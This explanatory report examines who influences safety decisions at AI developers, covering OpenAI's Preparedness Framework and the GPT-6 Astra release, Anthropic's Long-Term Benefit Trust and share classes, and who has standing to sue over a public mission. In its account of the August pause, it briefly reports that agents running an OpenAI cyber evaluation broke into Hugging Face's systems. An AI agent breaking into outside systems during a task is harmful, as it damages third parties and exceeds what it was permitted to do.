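# How people without a vote influence safety decisions at AI developers

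## Who makes safety decisions at an AI developer, and who has no vote?

A handful of companies build the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each company regularly makes safety decisions, including whether to train a model, how to test it, who may use it, when to pause or withdraw it, and which rules to follow. These decisions also affect people outside the company. For example, if a model can find unknown flaws in software, that matters to a hospital that runs the software, even if no one there has ever used a chatbot. Here, "stakeholder" means a person or group whom these decisions affect but who has no formal vote over them, such as employees, users, campaigners and exposed communities.

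AI companies say they serve people who have no vote. Cohen and Suzor (2024) observe in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that this settles very little, because people disagree about what the public interest requires of an AI system. That leaves the plainer questions of who decides, how others can dispute the decision, and who has to account for it afterwards.

### One model, from training to release

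OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and documented several of the decisions that led to the release. This makes Astra a useful example, although the documents are vague about who made those decisions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. A model reaches the lower of its two thresholds, High, if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a model needs adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it opens a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find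 and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks given only a broad goal.

Presumably, research leads proposed training Astra and executives allotted the computing power. But the Preparedness Framework mostly governs deployment and does not name anyone who approves the start of a training run. Neither does OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 that the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements.

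The roles are clearer from testing onwards. Staff compile the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing or propose stricter conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. OpenAI states that leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse leadership's decisions. OpenAI (2025) assigns oversight of major releases to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports and review decisions.

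Astra went through these stages in about four weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. In July, agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said Astra was not involved, but the company paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.

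OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls and that a large run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) started again on 28 August. On 1 September the company designated Astra as Critical and, in the same post, judged its safeguards good enough for release. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that a limited set of organisations in an OpenAI access programme would get the model first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers. Access to the strongest cyber capabilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers.

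Both OpenAI posts use "we" throughout, so although the framework suggests that the chief executive or a delegate made the final calls, a reader can't check. It is also debatable what the rules required. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical cyber model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted some of the development. The new safeguards may have met the condition by the time work resumed, but the leaders who judge that also decide on the release, and only the board is above them.

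Changing the rules is also a safety decision, and the process is similar. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the Safety Advisory Group and various executives may propose amendments, the legal department oversees the process, and the board committee sees any material amendments. Outsiders get to read the changes and the reasons for them no later than 30 days after the update.

### Who elects the board

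If only the board can overrule the chief executive, it matters a good deal who chooses its members. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect them, normally with one vote a share. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) write in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that under American corporate law, especially in Delaware, directors are supposed to favour shareholders' returns when safety and profit conflict. Courts leave managers plenty of latitude under the "business judgment rule", so a director can legally be cautious, but nearly every other norm and incentive around her discourages it.

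Shareholders in a founder-controlled company still elect the board, but the founder can decide the result by holding a class of shares with extra votes. If a company has 100 shares and the founder owns 15 that carry ten votes each, while the other 85 carry one vote each, the founder has 150 of the 235 votes, or 64%, with 15% of the shares. The familiar example among AI developers is Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds shares of this kind.

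In a public benefit corporation, shareholders still elect the board, but the directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider this form weak on its own. It relies on statements of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure, which they think do little to stop a company from using the public interest as a pretext. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a public benefit corporation that also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board.

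Some nonprofits have members who elect the board, while in others the sitting directors choose their successors. OpenAI began the second way, and its Safety and Security Committee still belongs to the board of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see a possibly severe accountability problem with this structure, since no shareholder can vote the directors out or sue them. It also protects the directors from investors who want returns.

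It is hard to say how much the shelter is worth. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman; he was back within about a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left. European foundations that own companies, which are common in Denmark, are a more encouraging precedent. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that foundation-owned companies generally perform as well financially as comparable firms, often with somewhat less risk-taking, and that the scarcer evidence on their social performance is also fairly favourable. It is unclear whether these findings apply to a business that needs enormous sums of capital and has rivals close behind.

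| Type of company | Who chooses the directors | Employees | Campaigners | Users and affected communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | Vote only on shares they own | Vote only on shares they can buy | No vote |
| Founder-controlled company | The founder, in practice | The founder outvotes any shares they own | The founder outvotes any shares they buy | No vote |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | As in an ordinary company, though directors must weigh their interests | As in an ordinary company | No vote, though directors must weigh their interests |
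| Nonprofit without voting members | The sitting directors | No vote | No vote, and no shares to buy | No vote, even where the mission names them |

Workers elect the boards of worker cooperatives, and customers elect those of credit unions and mutual insurers. The leading AI developers could have organised themselves this way but have not. Where they have taken power from shareholders, they have mostly given it to a body accountable only to itself.

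### What accountability means

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in a 2007 article, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane put more weight on standards in a 2005 article on abuses of power in world politics. In their account, some people have a right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether those others have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not.

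Grant and Keohane also ask who holds that right, and people disagree about the answer. Under what they call the delegation model, power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power. A chief executive who answers to the board, and a board that answers to shareholders, would be accountable enough. Under the participation model, power-holders answer to the people their decisions affect. The hospital with the vulnerable software has not entrusted OpenAI with any power, so it has a claim only under the participation model. Most complaints that people lack a vote rely on that model, often without any argument for it.

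It helps to keep three things apart that the word accountability tends to blur:

- **Influence** is any effect on the decision. A security researcher may publish a paper that persuades the Safety Advisory Group to ask for another safeguard. She has had influence, and nobody owes her so much as an email.
- **Answerability** is a duty to inform and explain, without any power to punish on the other side. OpenAI's commitment to publish reasons when it amends its governance framework is a modest case.
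- **A sanction** is a consequence that someone can impose, such as removal, a lawsuit, a fine or a costly departure. The board can reverse the chief executive's decision. A user who dislikes the published reasons cannot.

Accountability in Bovens's sense consists of answerability and sanction together. Influence without both still has some value, and a sanction can work even if nobody uses it. Cohen and Suzor note that the mere prospect of a challenge pushes people in power to stay responsive.

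### Voice, exit and the ladder of participation

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Voice means complaining from within the relationship, as an OpenAI employee does when she reports a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework through the company's channel for raising concerns. Exit means leaving, as a user does by cancelling a subscription. Hirschman argued that a credible threat to leave makes a complaint harder to ignore, but that if leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first and take the best complaints with them. In his terms, people who never had a relationship with the developer are in a weak position. A hospital cannot cancel its exposure to somebody else's cyberattack, so it has no exit and has to complain from outside.

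Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) is about people who are invited to take part in decisions but cannot change them. Arnstein had watched American officials consult poor neighbourhoods about urban programmes, and she ranked the arrangements by how much power citizens got. Manipulation and therapy are at the bottom. Informing, consultation and placation are in the middle, because they let citizens hear and speak but not make anyone act on what they say. Partnership, delegated power and citizen control are at the top.

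In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts and other stakeholders when it assesses risks or safeguards, which makes consultation optional. This is an example of the consultation rung on Arnstein's ladder of participation. Cohen and Suzor, who apply the ladder to AI companies, stress that the company typically chooses the occasion, the questions and the options, and judges whether the advice is feasible. In addition to consultation, they want people to be able to contest decisions outside the company's own procedures. This requires a capacity to organise, some separation of powers, and information that does not come only from the company.

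### Five questions for every route

Trustees, lawsuits, advisory panels and boycotts have little in common on the surface. Five questions make them comparable:

1. What can these people see?
2. Whom can they reach?
3. Must anyone reply?
4. What can they impose?
5. Can the developer remove them, or close the route?

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an employee who works outside the safety teams may request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on its capability level, with limits for highly sensitive material. She can also report a violation by the company, though it is her employer, and it undertakes to track the report and investigate appropriately. The framework gives her no power to impose a decision.

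A ChatGPT user is worse placed than an employee in nearly every respect. He can read the system card, OpenAI's published account of a model's tests and safeguards, though the company may redact it. He can send feedback or use a reporting form, both of which OpenAI lists among the ways it learns of safety incidents, but its framework doesn't commit the company to answering him. If he leaves, OpenAI loses only one subscription. He does risk less than the employee, because OpenAI can close his account but can't take away his job.

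Insiders can also lack independence. The Safety Advisory Group sees nearly everything and reports directly to top leadership, but on paper it has no independence, because the chief executive chooses its members and can decline to reappoint them after a year.

### Did the pressure cause the decision?

Companies change course for many reasons, and people who campaigned for a change tend to take credit for it. The evidence for such a claim comes in roughly four grades, and OpenAI's training pause of August 2026 shows how much each can establish.

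Timing is the weakest evidence. The pause came within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that the break-in caused it. But the finding that Astra might be Critical came in the same weeks, so timing alone cannot show which of the two led to the pause.

The company's own explanation is somewhat better evidence, since the company knows why it acted, but it is also written for an audience. A company may like to credit its own rules in order to look responsible, or public concern in order to look responsive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons for urgency. According to Fortune (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes strict controls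 that followed the incident and addressed vulnerabilities it had exposed. These statements can be reconciled with some effort, since an incident can trigger a decision without being its only cause, but they show how much a company's emphasis can change within three weeks.

Internal documents and testimony are stronger evidence, especially if they date from before anyone had a reason to make the story sound better. Minutes, emails or sworn evidence could show who argued for a pause and what they feared would happen without one, but OpenAI's posts about August include none of these.

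The best evidence on whether outside pressure mattered is a comparison with a similar case without it. OpenAI had already treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, but Fortune describes August as the first time it paused any development over safety. The August pause involved both a break-in and a possibly Critical model, and the framework requires a halt at Critical whatever the press or the victims say, so the comparison can't show which factor led to the pause. Separating them would require a case with a Critical model and no break-in, or a break-in and no Critical model. With so few developers and so few pauses, it may be a long time before either occurs.

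The pause may well have had two causes, either of which would have been enough. Outside pressure could also have influenced the wording of the framework much earlier, before OpenAI first published it in December 2023. A study of only the events of August would miss that influence.

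## How does Anthropic's trust act for people who hold no shares?

A shareholder can vote against a director, sell her shares or, if she owns enough of them, sue. The hospital with the vulnerable software can do none of this to the company that built the model. Anthropic tried to narrow this gap by letting the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, outsiders with no financial stake in the company, choose most of its board.

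When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it justified the arrangement by pointing to externalities, which are costs or benefits of a transaction that fall on people who never agreed to it, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly and can bargain over how it treats them. The general public can't, and company law gives only stockholders the right to elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic expected AI to create unusually large externalities. It also thought that being a public benefit corporation wasn't enough, because that status lets directors weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them answerable to the public.

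The trust is an indirect remedy. Members of the public still have no vote, but five trustees do, and they have a duty to use it so that Anthropic balances its stockholders' returns against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. This is still the delegation model in Grant and Keohane's terms, since most directors answer to whoever appointed them, but Anthropic has changed who appoints them.

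### How trustees get their seats and what they can do

The trust is a Delaware "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim rather than beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries, such as children for whom a parent has set money aside, can take a bad trustee to court.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Two of them worked on AI risk or national security: Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. The other three, Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, led charities. Trustees now elect their own successors, as the board of OpenAI's nonprofit does. Terms last one year, and only the other trustees vote on whether a trustee stays.

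The trustees' main power comes from one share of a special kind, Class T, which lets them choose, remove and replace the directors in the board's Class T seats. These directors take part in the board's decisions alongside those elected by shareholders. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would need directors willing to do it.

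The trustees can choose directors and give advice, but they do not manage the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's registration statement, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy.

The quality of the trustees' advice depends on what they know. Under the 2023 terms, Anthropic has to notify them of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. A merger would presumably count, but it is much less clear that a model release would. *The Filing*, on the commentary site thesythesis.ai, says that the trustees can also ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company describes the dangers its models pose. The site is a fairly weak source, but if it is correct, this right is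 more useful, because the trustees can seek a second opinion instead of waiting for notice.

### A majority that took five years

Anthropic first wrote the trust into its investment documents in 2021, as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect a director before 2023. In 2023 it created the Class T share and promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, with the number of seats rising as time passed and the company raised more money. Anthropic defended the delay by arguing that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more as the company's effects on society grow. It also called the trust an experiment that it was not ready to recommend to others.

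The trustees appointed their first director, Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, in 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. Chris Liddell joined the board in February 2026. He had been a senior official in the first Trump administration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). On 14 April 2026 the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority of the board.

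It was surprisingly hard to check whether the trust had appointed a majority of Anthropic's board, which means four of the seven directors. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, found that Anthropic's announcements credited the trust with appointing Kreps and Hastings but did not say who appointed Liddell. Either Liddell was the trust's fourth appointee, or Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, as a trust appointee. Kingston came to think the second more likely. If he is right, the trust's majority depended at first on a company executive.

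The trust's majority also didn't last long. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, less than six weeks after the announcement, which by Kingston's count left three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders. Libnanews reports that Anthropic's final prospectus, the document investors receive when a company sells its shares, promises the trust a majority of the board's *authorised* seats. Those include empty seats, which have no one to vote, so if the trustees are slow to replace a director, the trust can hold most of the seats but only half the votes.

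### Who votes on what since the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported a plan to give the founders extra votes for the first time, to insulate them from outside shareholders. By September the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. As a result, the company has five classes of shares.

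| Class | Who holds it | What the holders vote on | Share in profits? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | General matters, one vote a share, 49.9% of the total between them | Yes | No end date |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes | Becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors, a majority of the authorised seats | No | No end date |
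| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | General matters, always 50.1% of the total | No | After most of the founders have left |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A short list of special matters | No | Together with Class F |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of directors to every seat the trust does not fill. The founders and the trustees can therefore choose the whole board between them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

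The founders' 50.1% does not shrink when Anthropic issues more shares, and it doesn't depend on their wealth. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of her shares and keep her say. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can normally direct the whole block, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If no majority forms, the block's votes generally split the same way as the Class A holders' votes. The founders also have ordinary shares, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's holding at 1.6% of the total vote after the offering. Together these come to about 11%, so when the founders agree they control roughly 61% of a general vote.

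The founders' control can end if fewer than three of them remain in the LLC for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Four founders could leave without triggering this transition, and under the normal rule, two of the remaining three could then direct half the votes in the company. Dissolving the LLC would also end the arrangement.

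Once Class F is gone, Class A holders will elect the directors for the seats the trust doesn't fill, and the trust will keep its majority. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says the board will then split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Companies once widely used staggered terms to fend off hostile buyers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board at a single meeting, but the same delay hampers shareholders with a legitimate complaint.

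Class E gives employees a formal vote as employees, which is very unusual among AI developers. According to Popular AI, the vote covers "specified protections". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a detailed review of the filing on his blog thezvi, reports that Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares an employee has pledged to charity. An early recruit who has pledged many shares has far more votes than a colleague who joined last year, and someone who has pledged nothing has almost no say. Class E also ends when Class F does, so employees lose their vote once most of the founders are gone.

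### Could the trustees delay a release?

Suppose Anthropic's board has seven seats, four of them Class T. Suppose also that the executives want to release a new model next month, but the trustees have seen a worrying outside review and want the company to wait.

The trustees can't order a delay, but they can ask for one, and the directors they appointed would at least listen. If all four Class T directors agree, the board can vote four to three to postpone the release, and the executives have to comply. The founders' 50.1% does not help them here, because it counts at shareholders' meetings, and each director normally has one vote on the board.

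If one of the four directors sides with the executives, the executives win the vote. The trustees can then replace that director with someone who favours waiting, and no founder or investor has a vote on the replacement. So on paper the trustees can get their way, as long as they agree among themselves.

The trustees might still be too late. OpenAI took GPT-6 Astra from a first warning to release in about four weeks, and finding a suitable director who is willing to join a company in the middle of a dispute may take longer. If the trustees removed the reluctant director without a replacement, the board would be tied at three to three. A tied board cannot pass a motion to delay, so if the executives already had authority to release the model, they could still do so. Mowshowitz also warns that one of the Class T seats is "trickier" than the others, and the trust needs all of its seats for a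 majority on the seven-member board.

The trustees would also have to withstand pressure to back down afterwards. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman in 2023 and used it, but he was reinstated within about a week. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this that power inside an AI company may not match what is on paper. At Anthropic, the executives the trustees had overruled would include several founders, and much of the staff might well side with them. The rules favour the trustees in this example, but I would not be confident of the outcome.

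### Who must agree before the trust's powers change?

In 2023 Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to come by agreement, either between the trustees and the board or between the trustees and the other stockholders. It also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company reasoned that nobody gets a structure like this right the first time. The required majorities were to rise as the trust gained power.

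For a long time outsiders did not know how large those majorities were. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, then published the figures from the company's old charter, which accepted either of two majorities. The first required a specified share of the founders' voting stock, at least 50% of the preferred shares from the first funding round, and at least 75% of the other voting preferred shares. The second required 85% of all voting shares, excluding the trust's own, so holders of slightly more than 15% of those shares could protect the trust from a change made that way by refusing to agree.

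Those figures are now out of date. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the founders in this example would first have to agree among themselves. That normally takes four of the seven, although Libnanews reports that some decisions inside Founder LLC need more. They would then have to persuade the employees who hold Class E shares. Amazon and Google would have no say unless the law required a vote of Class N shareholders.

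Libnanews reports that Class T has its own conditions for amendment but doesn't list them. How easily the founders could win the employees' approval depends largely on the majority required. Suppose employees hold 100 Class E votes, and the ten people with the largest charitable pledges hold 60 of them. The founders could win a simple majority by persuading those ten long-serving colleagues, some of whom are probably friends. A 75% threshold would require many other employees' support too, which would make the employees a real obstacle.

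Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. According to The Standard, if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But the trustees could no longer choose directors who take that duty seriously.

### The February 2026 rewrite

The best available test of the trust is Anthropic's decision to loosen its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023. In that policy, the company pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A comprehensive rewrite took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on the risk reports and on published plans for safety work, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company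 had dropped the earlier pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Because several developers are close in capability, that condition rules out a pause most of the time.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on who could still make Anthropic hold back a training run, calls the old policy "the mast it untied", after Odysseus and the sirens. The essay concludes that management's own policy, customers, computing partners and public shareholders have each lost their force or never had any, which leaves the trust as the last candidate.

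Earlier versions of the policy had the board approve changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees should have had a chance to object to the February rewrite, but they had no veto. Their appointees were also not yet a majority of the board, since Narasimhan did not join until April. Kingston's account implies a board of six at the time, on which Kreps and Hastings were the trust's appointees and Liddell may have been a third. The appointees could have blocked the rewrite on their own, by forcing a tie, only if there were three of them.

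No trustee appears to have said in public whether the trust supported the rewrite, opposed it or asked for changes. There is also no public sign that any director voted against it. The pledge did not return after the trust gained its majority a few weeks later. Mowshowitz takes the October filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

The trustees may have agreed with the change. Even people with no money at stake can sincerely believe that a pause by one company mostly helps its less careful rivals. Or the trustees may have disliked the change but lacked the votes, the information or the will to oppose it. Minutes of the consultation would show which is true. Without them, the rewrite is no evidence that the trust has ever changed a safety decision, and only weak evidence that it can't.

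### How independent are the trustees?

One argument for the trust is that its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, whereas the founders, most employees and every investor gain when the company grows. The trustees don't need investors' approval to keep their seats, and issuing new shares can't take away their majority of the board. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but concluded that it had not solved the conflict between mission and profit. One weakness was the power of a supermajority of investors to end the arrangement, which Fortune called a "kill switch".

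The listing has reduced that danger, because outside investors cannot reach half of a general vote without the founders. But the power that investors lost went largely to the founders, who also run the company, so the trust is now more exposed to the management it exists to check. Anthropic would reply that its founders are the right people to hold that power. In the filing, which Reuters saw early and described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the company calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their financial motive but not their attachment to their own company and plans.

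Critics also complained for years that Anthropic cited the trust as a safeguard without publishing the trust agreement. The LessWrong post raised the concern that anyone who read the agreement might immediately conclude that the trust had no real power. The prospectus partly addresses this by setting out the trust's right to elect and remove directors. It came out about three years after Anthropic first presented the trust to the public as a safeguard.

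Christiano and Matheny are no longer trustees. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, but the list of trustees that Kingston gave some months later did not include him. Lichtenberg reports that by late October one of the five seats was empty and the trustees were Shah; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

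Before Stubbs joined, Kingston counted three trustees: Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke. He thought the trust might represent foreign policy and economic disruption well, but he saw less expertise in alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Mowshowitz, writing after Stubbs's appointment, still calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. This matters in the delayed-release example, where the trustees would have to judge whether a technical warning was serious enough to justify replacing a director. They can hire advisers, and at least one has shown interest in the subject. Kingston notes that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

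Because the trust alone elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent committee on nominations and governance. The Standard reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The board's safety and risk committee looks more independent, since its two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, are not Anthropic executives.

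### Can affected people reach a trustee?

No group that Anthropic's models affect can instruct, question or remove a trustee. The hospital can write to Shah, who chairs the trust, and he may find the letter persuasive, but he has no duty to answer it. The trustees also had no duty to answer the campaigners who issued a public statement against the listing. Users of Claude have no seat on the trust and no part in choosing trustees. When a trustee leaves, the remaining trustees choose the replacement. They do not have to hold hearings or explain to the public why they picked a director.

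The trust agreement, as its designers described it in 2023, lets the company and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough enforce its terms. These are the parties whose interests the trustees are supposed to weigh against everyone else's. Of the affected groups, employees with Class E votes come closest to having formal power over the trust. If Mowshowitz is right, they can help the founders overrule it or refuse to help, but that does not let them choose a trustee or make one explain a decision.

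## Who can hold a developer to its public mission in law?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a public mission in their founding documents, but a court can enforce it only if someone with standing, the legal right to sue, brings a case. Few people have standing. Enforcement falls mainly to state officials for a charity and mainly to shareholders for a public benefit corporation. At OpenAI, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation controls the public benefit corporation that builds the models, while Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no charity above it.

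### Who may sue on behalf of a charity

A charity has no shareholders, and the people it exists to help are often too numerous and too loosely defined to sue together. If each of them could sue separately, the charity might spend more on lawyers than on its purpose. American states therefore leave most enforcement to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. A charity's directors can usually sue too, and so can some donors. California's attorney general can also authorise a private person to sue in the state's name. Anyone else can ask the attorney general to act, who may decline.

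OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice says in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, represents the mission's beneficiaries, "all of humanity", in the matter of OpenAI. She has this role because OpenAI incorporated in Delaware. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also has authority because state law lets him supervise out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California.

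The hospital with the vulnerable software does have legal representatives of sorts in the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, they can issue subpoenas, oppose a restructuring and take directors to court. But the hospital can't instruct them, and its staff can't vote either of them out unless it is in Delaware or California. Both officials answer to their own states' voters, who have other interests in OpenAI. California, for example, has a financial interest. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

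### Could a campaign group buy the right to sue?

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance profit against other interests. But under the same section, the directors owe no duty to the people whose interests they must weigh. If they ignore a hospital's interests, for example, the hospital can't sue.

The public may not learn how the directors struck the balance. Directors must report on it to shareholders at least every two years, but the Delaware Code lets each company decide whether to publish the report and whether to have an outside body check its record.

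Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and only if they hold enough shares. Section 367 of the Delaware Code, *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023), sets the threshold at 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, at 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Shareholders can pool their holdings to reach it, according to Practical Law's guide for lawyers, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020).

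For a listed company worth $100 million, the two figures are the same. Above that size, the threshold stays at $2 million however large the company grows. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in May 2026, which gives some idea of how much a listing changes:

| Company | Value of 2% | Holding needed to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, worth $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
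| Listed, worth $100 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Listed, worth $852 billion | about $17 billion | $2 million |
| Unlisted, worth $852 billion | about $17 billion | about $17 billion |

No campaign group has $17 billion, but Anthropic is now on the Nasdaq, so 400 supporters with $5,000 of its shares each could reach the threshold together. A medium-sized charity could easily afford the same $2 million stake by itself, and would still own the shares after the lawsuit. The hospital could buy the shares with its endowment, though it would be suing as an investor and not as a potential victim.

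Supporters would find it harder to meet the timing rules than to raise the money. Their shares must be worth $2 million on the day the suit begins, so a group that bought exactly that much would lose its standing if the price fell by 1%. Buying $2.5 million would protect it against a fall of up to 20%. The Delaware Code's usual conditions for derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf, also apply. Shareholders must, for example, have already owned shares when the directors took the action being challenged. Supporters who bought Anthropic shares at the listing could therefore bring a derivative suit only over later decisions, not over the February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

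Shareholders who sued would probably lose. Under section 365, directors satisfy their duty if their decision was informed, if they had no personal interest in it, and if it was not so bad that no person of sound judgement would approve it. A board that read a model's test results, discussed the risks to hospitals and released it anyway would easily meet that standard. A group can gain the right to sue by buying $2 million of shares, but its claim would have a good chance of success only if the directors hadn't looked at the evidence or stood to gain personally.

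### OpenAI's first plan and the campaign against it

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed that a new public benefit corporation run the business, which would have ended the nonprofit's control over how OpenAI built its models. The nonprofit would have received shares in the corporation, making it very rich, and spent the proceeds on charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

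OpenAI's plan to turn its nonprofit into an ordinary investor would also have changed who could enforce the mission. As long as a charity controls OpenAI, an attorney general can ask whether the charity is using that control for its charitable purpose. Under the plan, the new company's directors would have had the duty to weigh the public's interests, and only holders of at least 2% of its shares could have sued to enforce that duty.

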